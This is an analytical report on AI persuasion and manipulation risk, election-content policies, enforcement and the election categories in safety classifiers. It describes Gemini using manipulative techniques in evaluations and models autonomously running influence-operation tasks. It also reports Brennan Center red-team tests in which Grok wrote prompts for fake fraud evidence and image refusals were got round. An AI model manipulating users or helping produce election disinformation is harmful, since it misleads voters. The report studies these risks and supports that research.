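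## Harmful manipulation returns through Google DeepMind and EU law

Five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for a very similar risk, which it called "harmful manipulation". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the threshold on 22 September 2025. The European Union had included the same risk in its code of practice for general-purpose AI that July. In May 2026 OpenAI, which had signed the code, put manipulation back on one of its own lists, but without a threshold.

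### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) centers on Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its conversations, and if doing so is reasonably likely to cause severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI.

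The second condition excludes manipulation that is widespread but does no severe harm, such as a chatbot talking millions of people into changing their toothpaste. Unlike OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind doesn't define "severe" by a number of deaths or dollars, which leaves room for political harm. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes "democratic degradation" among the possible outcomes of manipulation, along with economic, physical and psychological harm.

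Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the critical level to give itself time to prepare. If a model reaches the critical level, the company must develop and test safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before the company releases the model widely. The company may also consider whether a rival's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards, because releasing its own model would then add little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, safeguards would fall to the level of the least careful developer.

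Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security against theft of a model that reaches the manipulation level. It reasons that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. One of OpenAI's five criteria requires a harm to be immediate or irreparable, so the two companies may have seen the problem similarly. However, Google DeepMind kept the threshold and took the slowness as a reason to avoid very costly security.

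The company calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. The next version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, kept the definition and raised the recommended security to guard better against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, which cover weapons and loss of control of AI but not manipulation. Ordinary election interference would probably fit best at that lower level, so the framework still has a gap there.

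### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

When Axios asked what Google was doing about manipulation, a representative pointed to a new set of evaluations (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The report on Gemini 3 Pro describes two kinds of evaluation.

The first measures propensity, or how often a model tries manipulative techniques. A second chatbot plays a user with a decision to make, and an automated system counts the techniques in the conversation. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when the testers told it to persuade and when they only asked it to help the user decide.

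The second measures efficacy, or whether people change their minds, and the company relies mainly on this one to judge whether a model is near the threshold. The company recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Of these, 421 chatted with a model that was told to persuade them of a set position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Participants rated their opinion before and afterwards. To measure behaviour, the researchers also asked whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

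Both Gemini models beat the flashcards on most measures. The newer model tried more manipulative techniques than the older one, but Google DeepMind found no significant difference between them in changing people's minds. The comparison with flashcards also can't separate manipulation from good argument, because a chatbot that answered each objection with accurate facts would do well too.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the largest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. This ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how many flashcard readers changed their minds. If 20 in 100 did (odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25), a ratio of 3.6 would raise the odds to 0.9, meaning that about 47 in 100 chatbot users changed theirs. If only 5 in 100 flashcard readers did, the same ratio would give about 16 in 100 chatbot users. Google DeepMind judged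 that neither model reached the alert threshold, but neither report gives the odds ratio that would have triggered an alert.

In March 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) described a larger project of nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. In some tests, a model tried to influence simulated investment decisions, and in others, people's preferences for dietary supplements. The models were least effective on health. Success in one domain did not predict success in another, so a test about investments can't replace a test about elections. King also cautions that behaviour in a controlled study may not predict behaviour outside it. Google DeepMind released the materials so other researchers can run similar studies.

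Google DeepMind has kept the category since then. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a separate assessment of manipulation that includes testing by outsiders. However, the report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections only for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

A model may still agree to persuade even if its developer has set a threshold for severe harm. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how often models attempt persuasion when asked. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus almost always tried to persuade on controversial topics and conspiracy theories. In the later round, GPT and Claude models improved, but Gemini got worse, even though Google DeepMind was the only one of the three developers that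 had just added a manipulation threshold.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in several rounds from late 2024. Developers can sign the code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act complained to the European Commission that the third draft would make it voluntary to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final text of 10 July 2025 requires signatories to always assess four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by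 targeting large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. The drafters added that such abilities could undermine democratic processes.

For each of the four risks, a signatory must:

1. work out how the harm could come about, and run up-to-date evaluations of the model;
2. estimate how likely and how severe the harm is;
3. define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable;
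4. add safeguards or hold the model back if the risk is too high, and keep monitoring after release;
5. report the assessment to the EU's AI Office.

The third duty matters most for comparing companies. For other systemic risks, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers do not suit the risk. The code does not offer that alternative for the four named risks, which include manipulation, so manipulation should have tiers.

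The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 it proposed amendments, known as the digital omnibus, that would mainly postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and would leave the duties on systemic risk in place.

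The law may have influenced Google DeepMind, since Google signed the code and Google DeepMind added its threshold about ten weeks after the code's final text appeared. The 2025 framework also refers once to managing "systemic risk", the Act's term, which the 2026 version replaces with "significant and severe risk". But in the announcement, the company credits its own research on manipulation, some of which dates from 2024, before the code existed. The company may have planned the threshold anyway and found that the code made it more urgent.

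Other developers adopted the category too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on harmful manipulation beside those on weapons and cybersecurity. xAI had signed only the code's safety and security chapter, the one that covers manipulation. A version comparison posted by the evaluation organisation METR (2025) shows that another developer's framework uses the same four risks as the code. When several competitors adopt an identical list within a year, a shared legal requirement is a more likely explanation than independent discovery.

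### What OpenAI restored in May 2026

OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, about two months before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules. It still called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The new framework covers the code's four risks. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. This category must come from European law, because California's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, cyberattacks, certain crimes committed by an AI system and loss of control, but not manipulation.

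OpenAI set three tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. For manipulation, it wrote only a paragraph explaining that the approach "remains exploratory" and that "this risk tier" may change substantially, although OpenAI has not defined one.

| Document | Category | Threshold | What happens at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Persuasion | Four levels | No release unless safeguards bring the risk down to Medium |
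| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | None | None | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2026 | Harmful manipulation | One, exploratory | Safety case and internal approval before wide release |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Harmful manipulation | None | Nothing |

The missing tiers affect release decisions. OpenAI says it reviews the tiers for each risk when deciding whether the remaining danger is acceptable, and that it will not deploy a model whose risk is too high. It has no tiers to review for manipulation, so nobody outside the company can say what "too high" would mean for that risk. OpenAI also estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but says it is at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation.

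OpenAI's explanation is that manipulation is new as a systemic risk area. The legal category is new, but the company had defined four levels of persuasion in 2023 and rated its models on them for more than a year. It could have revised those levels and marked them as provisional. It did this for loss of control, where it calls most of the tiers exploratory but still describes three in detail.

OpenAI argues more convincingly that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing beforehand, which is consistent with its earlier doubts about whether tests capture real-world persuasion. Monitoring can catch a campaign that makes skilful use of a fairly unpersuasive model. But it starts only after release, and the code calls for both evaluation and monitoring. On a plain reading of the code, OpenAI's treatment of manipulation falls short, though the AI Office may accept a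 provisional approach while the science develops.

European law therefore restored the name and a duty to account for the risk. OpenAI must document its assessments in a report on each covered model, and a regulator can now question them. The law did not restore the level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would once have had to withhold a model.

### What the large experiments measured

Several large experiments now show that researchers can measure at least part of persuasion quite precisely. This weakens a possible excuse for OpenAI setting no tiers, which is that nobody can measure persuasion.

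The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. They ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants discussed an issue with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, and the researchers compared their opinions with those of a control group. The most persuasive setup moved opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who were initially opposed.

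Training a model specifically to persuade increased the effect by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point on average. The most effective technique was filling the conversation with facts and evidence, which fits Google DeepMind's finding that more manipulative techniques did not make Gemini 3 Pro more effective.

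The researchers checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive setup, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. A company that trained a chatbot only to win arguments could therefore end up with one that misinforms people, even if nobody told it to lie.

When Hackenburg's team contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained. OpenAI's study of GPT-4o's voice had found almost no effect left after a week. The topics may explain the difference, since OpenAI asked about party preference, which is often part of a person's identity, while many of the 707 issues in Hackenburg's study were policies that people may rarely have thought about.

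In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of real candidates. Before the 2024 US election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections moved opposing voters by around 10 points. The chatbots relied mostly on facts and evidence here too, and became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

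Lin's team found larger effects than political advertisements usually have. But in two experiments with 10,417 people, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks LLM Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025), Zhongren Chen and colleagues found chatbots only about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. They also found traditional campaigns much easier to expand, because people have to agree to talk to a chatbot before it can persuade them.

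These studies answer part of OpenAI's objection. A developer could recruit a few thousand people, compare a new model with the previous one and check again after a month. It could set a tier at, say, twice the effect of a professional campaign advertisement. Hackenburg's results also suggest that the developer should test a version trained to persuade, because the ordinary version would understate what a determined customer could achieve. OpenAI promised tests of this kind in 2023. Testing on people would be slower and more expensive than automated testing, but it could measure the effect.

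### From a changed opinion to a changed election

A four-point shift on a 100-point scale does not mean that 4% of people change their vote, because someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study and held a whole conversation, while real voters can stop at any time.

Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes in 2020. If a chatbot campaigning for him had held full conversations with a million Trump supporters a month before the election, and 2% of them would have switched sides if they had voted that day, it would have persuaded 20,000 people. If 40% of the effect lasted until the election, 8,000 would have actually switched. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would have moved by 16,000 votes, enough to change a result that close. But about 2.46 million Georgians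 voted for Trump, so the campaign would have needed full conversations with about two in five of them. Trump's campaign could also have run its own chatbot and cancelled some of the effect.

Reaching enough people is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than persuading them. Reaching them is much easier for whoever controls a popular chatbot, because voters already ask it questions. A developer, or an employee who secretly changed the model's instructions, could bias millions of ordinary conversations. Monitoring customers would not catch this, because the customers would be the targets.

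Even a changed result might not count as severe harm, depending on whose definition one uses. The experiments can't settle that question or measure reach. Tests for other dangers have a similar limitation. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind concedes that model evaluations for biological and chemical threats are often "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", partly because practical laboratory skill is hard to test in text. Both companies still set thresholds for biological and chemical threats.

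## AI companies' rules on campaigning and election content

When OpenAI stopped testing its models for persuasion in April 2025, it pointed to its ban on political campaigning and lobbying as one of the safeguards that remained. Anthropic had a similar ban but switched that September to rules aimed mainly at deception. Both companies put these rules in their usage policies and had to apply them during the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

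### Anthropic's old rule and its replacements

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force from 6 June 2024, banned customers from using Claude to support any candidate, party, issue or position, or to lobby officials. Read literally, it barred a charity from using Claude to draft a letter to a senator in favour of a bill.

On 15 August 2025 Anthropic announced a narrower rule that would take effect a month later, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. The new section, headed "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes or Engage in Targeted Campaign Activities", dropped the general bans and prohibited deceiving voters, disrupting elections and certain kinds of voter targeting. Anthropic explained that it had adopted the general bans because the risks of AI-generated political content were unknown. Users had since told the company that the bans also hindered policy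 research, civic education and political writing.

Anthropic has since changed the text again. In its *Usage Policy* as of late November 2026, the heading is just "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes", and the list below it has no entry on voter targeting.

| Subject | June 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting a candidate or cause | Banned: "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position" | No general ban |
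| Lobbying | Banned: "political lobbying to actively influence the decisions of government officials" | No general ban, but customers may not "intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of a message |
| False claims about voting | Banned: "false or misleading information on election laws, procedures and security" | Banned: "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts" |
| Mass messages to voters | Covered by the ban on campaigning | Banned if they "conceal their artificial origin" |

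Suppose a city council candidate asks Claude for a speech urging residents to vote for her. The 2024 policy prohibited this, but both later versions permit it if the speech is not misleading. If one of her supporters asks for a notice with the wrong closing time for polling stations in her rival's best district, all three versions prohibit writing it.

A door-knocking script aimed at retired teachers is a harder case. The 2024 policy clearly banned it. Under the 2025 rule, whether it was allowed depended on what counted as targeting, since one script for a whole group is much less personal than a message built from each voter's data. The current policy permits the script if it is honest.

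The August 2025 update also strengthened Anthropic's rules on weapons, and the current version of the policy has a new section on deceptive campaigns. Customers may not run fake accounts, disguise a network of websites as independent news outlets, or plant misleading sources for search engines and AI systems to find. They also may not build or sell tools for any of this.

One of the names changed too. In June 2026, Bernard found it notable that Anthropic still openly used the word "misinformation" (*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*). By November the heading used "disinformation", which usually implies intent to deceive, though the list below it still covered misleading claims.

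### How OpenAI defines campaigning

OpenAI's usage policies still contain an unqualified ban on political campaigning and lobbying. But its help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use ChatGPT to write internal memos, analyse data and draft speeches that a person will deliver. They may not use it to produce campaign emails, texts or posts, to decide which voter should get which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to voters.

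The city council candidate could therefore get her speech from ChatGPT, but the false notice would break the rules. The door-knocking script is harder to classify, because OpenAI's help page allows scripts that a person will deliver but bans "segmented campaign messages for distribution", even if a human reviews them. OpenAI would probably allow one script for retired teachers, but probably not 40 scripts for 40 groups of voters.

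Bernard contrasts the formal ban with OpenAI's narrower account of it. The gap already existed in 2023, when Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, told The New York Times that campaigns could use OpenAI's tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow". OpenAI revised its wording after the newspaper got in touch, according to *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on the company's developer forum. The help page may therefore describe what OpenAI meant all along, but a campaign worker who reads only the policy would conclude that ChatGPT is not allowed to help with a speech.

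OpenAI's reason for the ban has changed. Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI wrote that it would not allow campaigning applications until it knew more about how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. Testing models for persuasion was an obvious way to learn more, but the company stopped the tests and kept the ban. OpenAI now says on the help page that the limits give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. No test result could show that this period is over, so OpenAI can keep or drop the ban at its discretion.

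### How well OpenAI enforces its ban

Most of the public evidence on enforcement dates from 2023 and 2024, and much of it is unflattering. In 2023 OpenAI acted against a company that promoted ChatGPT for political work. Futurism's *This is what it took?* describes this as the first known case of OpenAI policing how other firms advertised its technology. OpenAI also said it was building a classifier to detect large amounts of campaign material. But later that year The Washington Post found it easy to get ChatGPT to break the rules, as Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* reported. The Mozilla Foundation then used an ordinary paid subscription to make personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes.

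OpenAI enforced a different rule, against generating images of real candidates, on a larger scale. In the month before the 2024 US election, it rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of people on the two main parties' tickets, according to Greene (2025). This shows the filter was active, but its success rate also depends on how many such pictures got through.

A ban on scaled messaging is difficult to enforce because a request for one fundraising email looks the same whether the customer sends it to ten friends or ten million voters. OpenAI can count how many messages an account generates, but not how many people receive each one.

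OpenAI has had visible success against covert operations. In October 2026 it reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). That operation would also have broken Anthropic's narrower rules, so stopping it doesn't show whether OpenAI's wider ban on campaigning works.

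### Safeguards for the 2026 midterms

Before the 2024 elections, the main AI companies signed an accord in Munich, promising to prevent AI from harming elections. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, said in an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that by August 2026 the accord's website seemed to have disappeared and there had been no recent reports on progress. He thought that a changed political environment had relieved companies of pressure to keep their promise.

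The companies' plans differed a lot. The table draws on Bernard's June 2026 survey, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026, updated 20 October), and Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

| Company | Voting information | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Official voting details from the nonprofit Democracy Works; live vote counts from the Associated Press | Cartoon style for scenes of election interference; invisible watermarks |
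| Anthropic | A banner linking to Democracy Works' voter guide | Claude does not generate images |
| Google | Links to official sources | Invisible watermarks; no election limits described for its image tools |
| Meta | No measures announced for its Meta AI chatbot | Labels for AI images on its platforms; no safeguards described for its own generator |
| xAI | No clear election policy | No clear election policy |

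OpenAI also refused political advertisements and gave makers of voting systems free access to models that could find security flaws in their products.

Anthropic published the most detailed test results. It gave its models 300 harmful election requests, such as attempts to create misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. The legitimate set included requests for campaign content, which the 2024 policy had banned, so Anthropic now counts refusing to write it as a mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or all but about one of the 600 requests.

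The models did less well in longer simulated conversations in which someone tried to build an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. For the first time, Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run such an operation on their own. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks. With safeguards, the latest models refused almost all of them. Anthropic wrote and graded these tests itself, but they measure a dangerous ability before release, as OpenAI's persuasion ratings once did.

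### The Brennan Center's tests of image generators

The Brennan Center tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026. Six chatbots refused to endorse false claims about rigged voting machines and mass fraud, even when the researchers kept pressing. But about half of the replies contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

The researchers then tried to make fake evidence for the same claims. They asked chatbots to write 100 prompts that would work in any image or video tool, and most refused. xAI's Grok complied, replying that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. Norden thinks this referred to Grok's published instructions, which prohibited help with things like nuclear bombs and child pornography but did not mention elections. The missing category may have led Grok to comply, but this is uncertain because in a later run it wrote the prompts without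 mentioning the list.

All six image generators in the spring test produced convincing fakes, including a picture of a person stuffing a drop box with postal ballots and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some refusals were easy to get round. Runway, a video and image tool, replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary post, but Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers uploaded the picture to it.

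The Center repeated the image tests in October. According to Ahmed and Doyle's *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (2026), only one of the six companies had made real safety improvements. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that two tools had made convincing fakes easier to create and the rest had changed little.

| Tool | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
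|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Some realistic fakes; the fast version removed a "fictional" mark from a fake government memo | Cartoons instead of realistic fakes; the slower version refused to make the memo |
| Gemini | Visible watermark | More realistic images with no visible watermark, though an invisible one remained |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on postal voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |

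The Center's headline, that major models are "more willing than ever" to create such images, slightly overstates these results. Image generators can respond differently to the same prompt, so Meta AI's change on one document could be partly chance. Gemini's change was more in labelling and realism than in willingness. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran 40 prompts through four image tools and got election disinformation in 41% of 160 attempts, according to its report *Fake Image Factories*. That test used different prompts and tools, so a longer trend is hard to establish.

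OpenAI's improvement came from a specific measure rather than from its ban on campaigning. The measure turns scenes of election interference, and images that might discourage voting, into cartoons. The company still has to recognise such requests, but it does not have to work out whether the customer is a satirist or a propagandist, because a cartoon is poor evidence of fraud. This avoids some of the difficulty California had in defining a deceptive deepfake.

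Ahmed recommends that companies treat election content as a category that needs extra caution. A written category is not enough, because in the tests the two versions of ChatGPT handled the fake memo differently under the same policy.

### Did the narrower rule weaken protection?

Anthropic's old ban must have covered a lot of legitimate work, because supporting a candidate, a cause or a bill is a normal part of democracy. Most of the obviously harmful uses, such as lying about polling hours, had their own entries in the 2024 policy, and Anthropic kept or expanded those entries. Dropping the general ban therefore looks more like a correction than most of the changes at YouTube and Meta do. However, there is no evidence of the error from before the decision. Anthropic reported that users had complained, but it did not say how many legitimate requests the ban had stopped.

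The change may also have had a commercial motive, since campaigns, lobbyists and consultants are potential customers. Political pressure is another possible motive, because the announcement came about three weeks after the White House demanded that AI companies avoid political bias. However, no public document connects the two events, and removing the old ban would have done little to meet that demand because the ban applied to every party.

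One advantage of the broad ban was that nobody had to prove deception. Suppose a customer asks for 500 letters to a local newspaper, each from a different resident who opposes a new tax. The current policy permits the request if 500 real residents will check and sign the letters, but prohibits it if a consultant will send them all under invented names. Claude would write the same letters in both cases. The 2024 ban prohibited both, so Anthropic did not need to know who would sign.

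This advantage depended on enforcement, and the early tests of ChatGPT suggest that companies struggled to enforce broad bans. A weakly enforced ban mostly restrains customers who read and intend to follow the rules, and they are the least likely to run a deceptive campaign.

Removing the rule on voter targeting is harder to defend as a correction, because targeting was one of the risks Anthropic singled out in 2025 and Anthropic gives no reason for the removal in its current policy. The removal may have little practical effect, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring a conversation to the individual hardly made it more persuasive. But targeting can still help a campaign choose whom to contact, which their experiments did not measure.

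Chatbots that talk to voters are probably the more important gap. Campaigns are using them more, and *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) warns that they may give voters false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse. OpenAI bans such chatbots, while Anthropic's current policy allows them if they disclose that they are AI and do not mislead anyone. Since chatbots persuade mostly with facts and evidence, a ban on deception leaves much of their influence intact. Some people would not call that a harm, because campaigns ought to persuade voters with accurate facts. But the most persuasive chatbots tend to be less accurate, and a campaign might not notice their errors across thousands of private conversations.

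## The elections label in safety classifiers and benchmarks

AI companies can forbid false claims about voting in their usage policies, but they need software, called a safety classifier, to find those claims among millions of conversations. The classifier looks for the categories in its hazard taxonomy. Meta added an elections category to its Llama Guard classifiers in 2024 and has kept it. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that runs AI benchmarks, listed elections as a separate hazard in April 2024 but had merged it into a broader category by December.

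### How a classifier uses its list

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to judge text. A developer's software gives it an instruction, a list of coded categories and a conversation, and asks it to judge either the user's last message or the chatbot's last reply. Meta tells developers that the first line of the answer must be "safe" or "unsafe" and that, if the text is unsafe, a second line must list the codes of the violated categories. If a chatbot told someone in Ohio that she could vote by text message, the correct output would be "unsafe" and then "S13", the code for elections.

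This verdict is based on a score. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the model card for one version of the classifier, defines the score as the probability that the model gives to "unsafe" as the first word of its answer. The developer chooses the cut-off and how to respond to the verdict.

A code's meaning can change between versions. S9 meant hate in version 2 but indiscriminate weapons in version 3, so a company that upgraded without adjusting its software would file reports about weapons under hate. New codes are easier to handle. Mozilla.ai's guide to its own tool, *llama guard*, explains that the tool keeps codes it doesn't recognise, so additions to the taxonomy still show up. But when a category is removed, the classifier stops returning its code, which looks the same as a month without violations in that category.

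### Llama Guard's elections category

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists eleven categories for Llama Guard 2, and neither elections nor defamation is among them. Meta probably left them out because a classifier can't look up facts. In the forum thread *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, Meta advised combining the classifier with a document search for any category that needs current information.

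Llama Guard 3, which Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), added both categories in July 2024, along with one for abuse of tools that run code. Llama Guard 4, released on 29 April 2025 according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025), kept all three.

S13 covers replies containing "factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes", including when, where and how to vote. That leaves out much of what other companies' election rules cover:

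- Persuasion that makes no false claim about the voting process, however manipulative it is.
- Lies about a candidate. These count as defamation if they are likely to injure a living person's reputation.
- Help with disrupting a vote, if the reply contains no false information. Threats and intimidation come under non-violent crimes.
- Most election deepfakes. Meta's instructions for the version of Llama Guard 3 that reads images say that it does not support AI-generated ones.

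False claims about past elections are a borderline case. A claim that voting machines switched millions of votes is about electoral processes, so S13 should cover it. But a bare statement that an election "was stolen" doesn't describe a process, so reasonable people could disagree about whether S13 applies.

### MLCommons merges elections into "specialized advice"

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) named thirteen hazards. To qualify, a hazard had to be widely recognised as illegal or pose an especially high risk to society or to individuals. The paper's two examples of a high risk to society were election misinformation and help with developing indiscriminate weapons. The benchmark had 43,090 test prompts for seven of the hazards, including weapons, and left the other six, including elections, for later versions.

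The full benchmark, AILuminate, came out in December 2024 (AIwire, *Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024) and covers twelve hazards. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) puts elections under "specialized advice", along with financial, health and legal matters.

The merger changed what counts as a failure. A chatbot may give electoral advice if it adds a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to verify the information, or links to an authoritative source. Ghosh and colleagues tell the people who label replies to ignore whether the advice is true. A chatbot that gives a voting date therefore passes if it includes a disclaimer or such a link and fails if it doesn't, whether or not the date is correct.

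Specialized advice is also a "contextual" hazard, so whoever applies the standard may leave it out when it isn't relevant to their product. Sexual content is the only other contextual hazard. The remaining ten hazards are a minimum for all models in all regions.

A merged category also hides how a chatbot does on each subject. The official test has 1,000 prompts per category. If 250 of the specialized advice prompts concerned elections, a chatbot that failed 80 of those and 20 of the other 750 would get the same grade as one that failed 25 election prompts and 75 others. A customer comparing the two grades could not tell that the first chatbot fails almost a third of the election prompts.

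| List | Date | Place of elections | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | None | Nothing |
| MLCommons v0.5 | April 2024 | Separate hazard | Not tested |
| Llama Guard 3 | July 2024 | Separate category, S13 | False information about voting |
| AILuminate v1.0 | December 2024 | Part of specialized advice | Advice without a disclaimer |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Separate category, S13 | False information about voting |

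Ghosh and colleagues don't seem to explain the merger, but the most likely reason is that the accuracy of voting information is hard to measure. They apply one set of rules everywhere and acknowledge that the standard is "in no way regionalized", but the correct answers about voting differ from place to place. Anyone can check for a disclaimer without knowing local law. There is no sign of political pressure, since the benchmark came out a month after the US election but MLCommons had been planning since April to release it by the end of the year.

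The disclaimer rule has some merit, since a user who follows a link to an election office will get the right date whatever the chatbot said. AILuminate was also the first version of the benchmark to test chatbots on elections. But the merger weakened the category as written, because a hazard that MLCommons had mentioned alongside weapons became an optional part of a test that doesn't measure accuracy.

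Later versions have not reversed the merger. Version 1.1 added French but kept twelve categories, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. The newer tests described in MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, which have covered 109 models, also use twelve. The older list remains in use elsewhere. Llama Guard 4 still has a separate elections category, although Meta based its categories on MLCommons' taxonomy. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how chatbots refuse requests, sorts its results by Llama Guard 3's fourteen categories.

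### Why a high score may mean little

"The polls close at 8 p.m." is true in California but false in New York, where they close at 9. Closing times can also change from year to year, and a judge can extend voting hours on election day. A classifier often has no information about where the user lives, and its training data doesn't cover later changes to election law. An old classifier may therefore accept a statement of a rule that a state has since repealed, or flag a correct statement of the new one. Meta warns in its descriptions of Llama Guard 3 and 4 that elections, defamation and intellectual property may require "factual, up-to-date knowledge". It recommends more complex systems for products where these categories matter a lot.

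Elections nevertheless look like one of the easiest categories in Meta's published results. The *Llama Guard 3-11B-vision Model Card* gives an F1 score for each category. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Elections scored 0.957, third out of thirteen, behind weapons (0.995) and defamation (0.967). Child exploitation came last with 0.698. In another of Meta's tests, filtering Llama 3's replies with Llama Guard 3 eliminated every election violation.

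These results are compatible with Meta's warning if Meta's test consisted mostly of obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that people can vote by text message. A classifier can detect those without information about when polls close in New York. Meta's card gives no examples of the election items, so it is hard to tell what the score measured.

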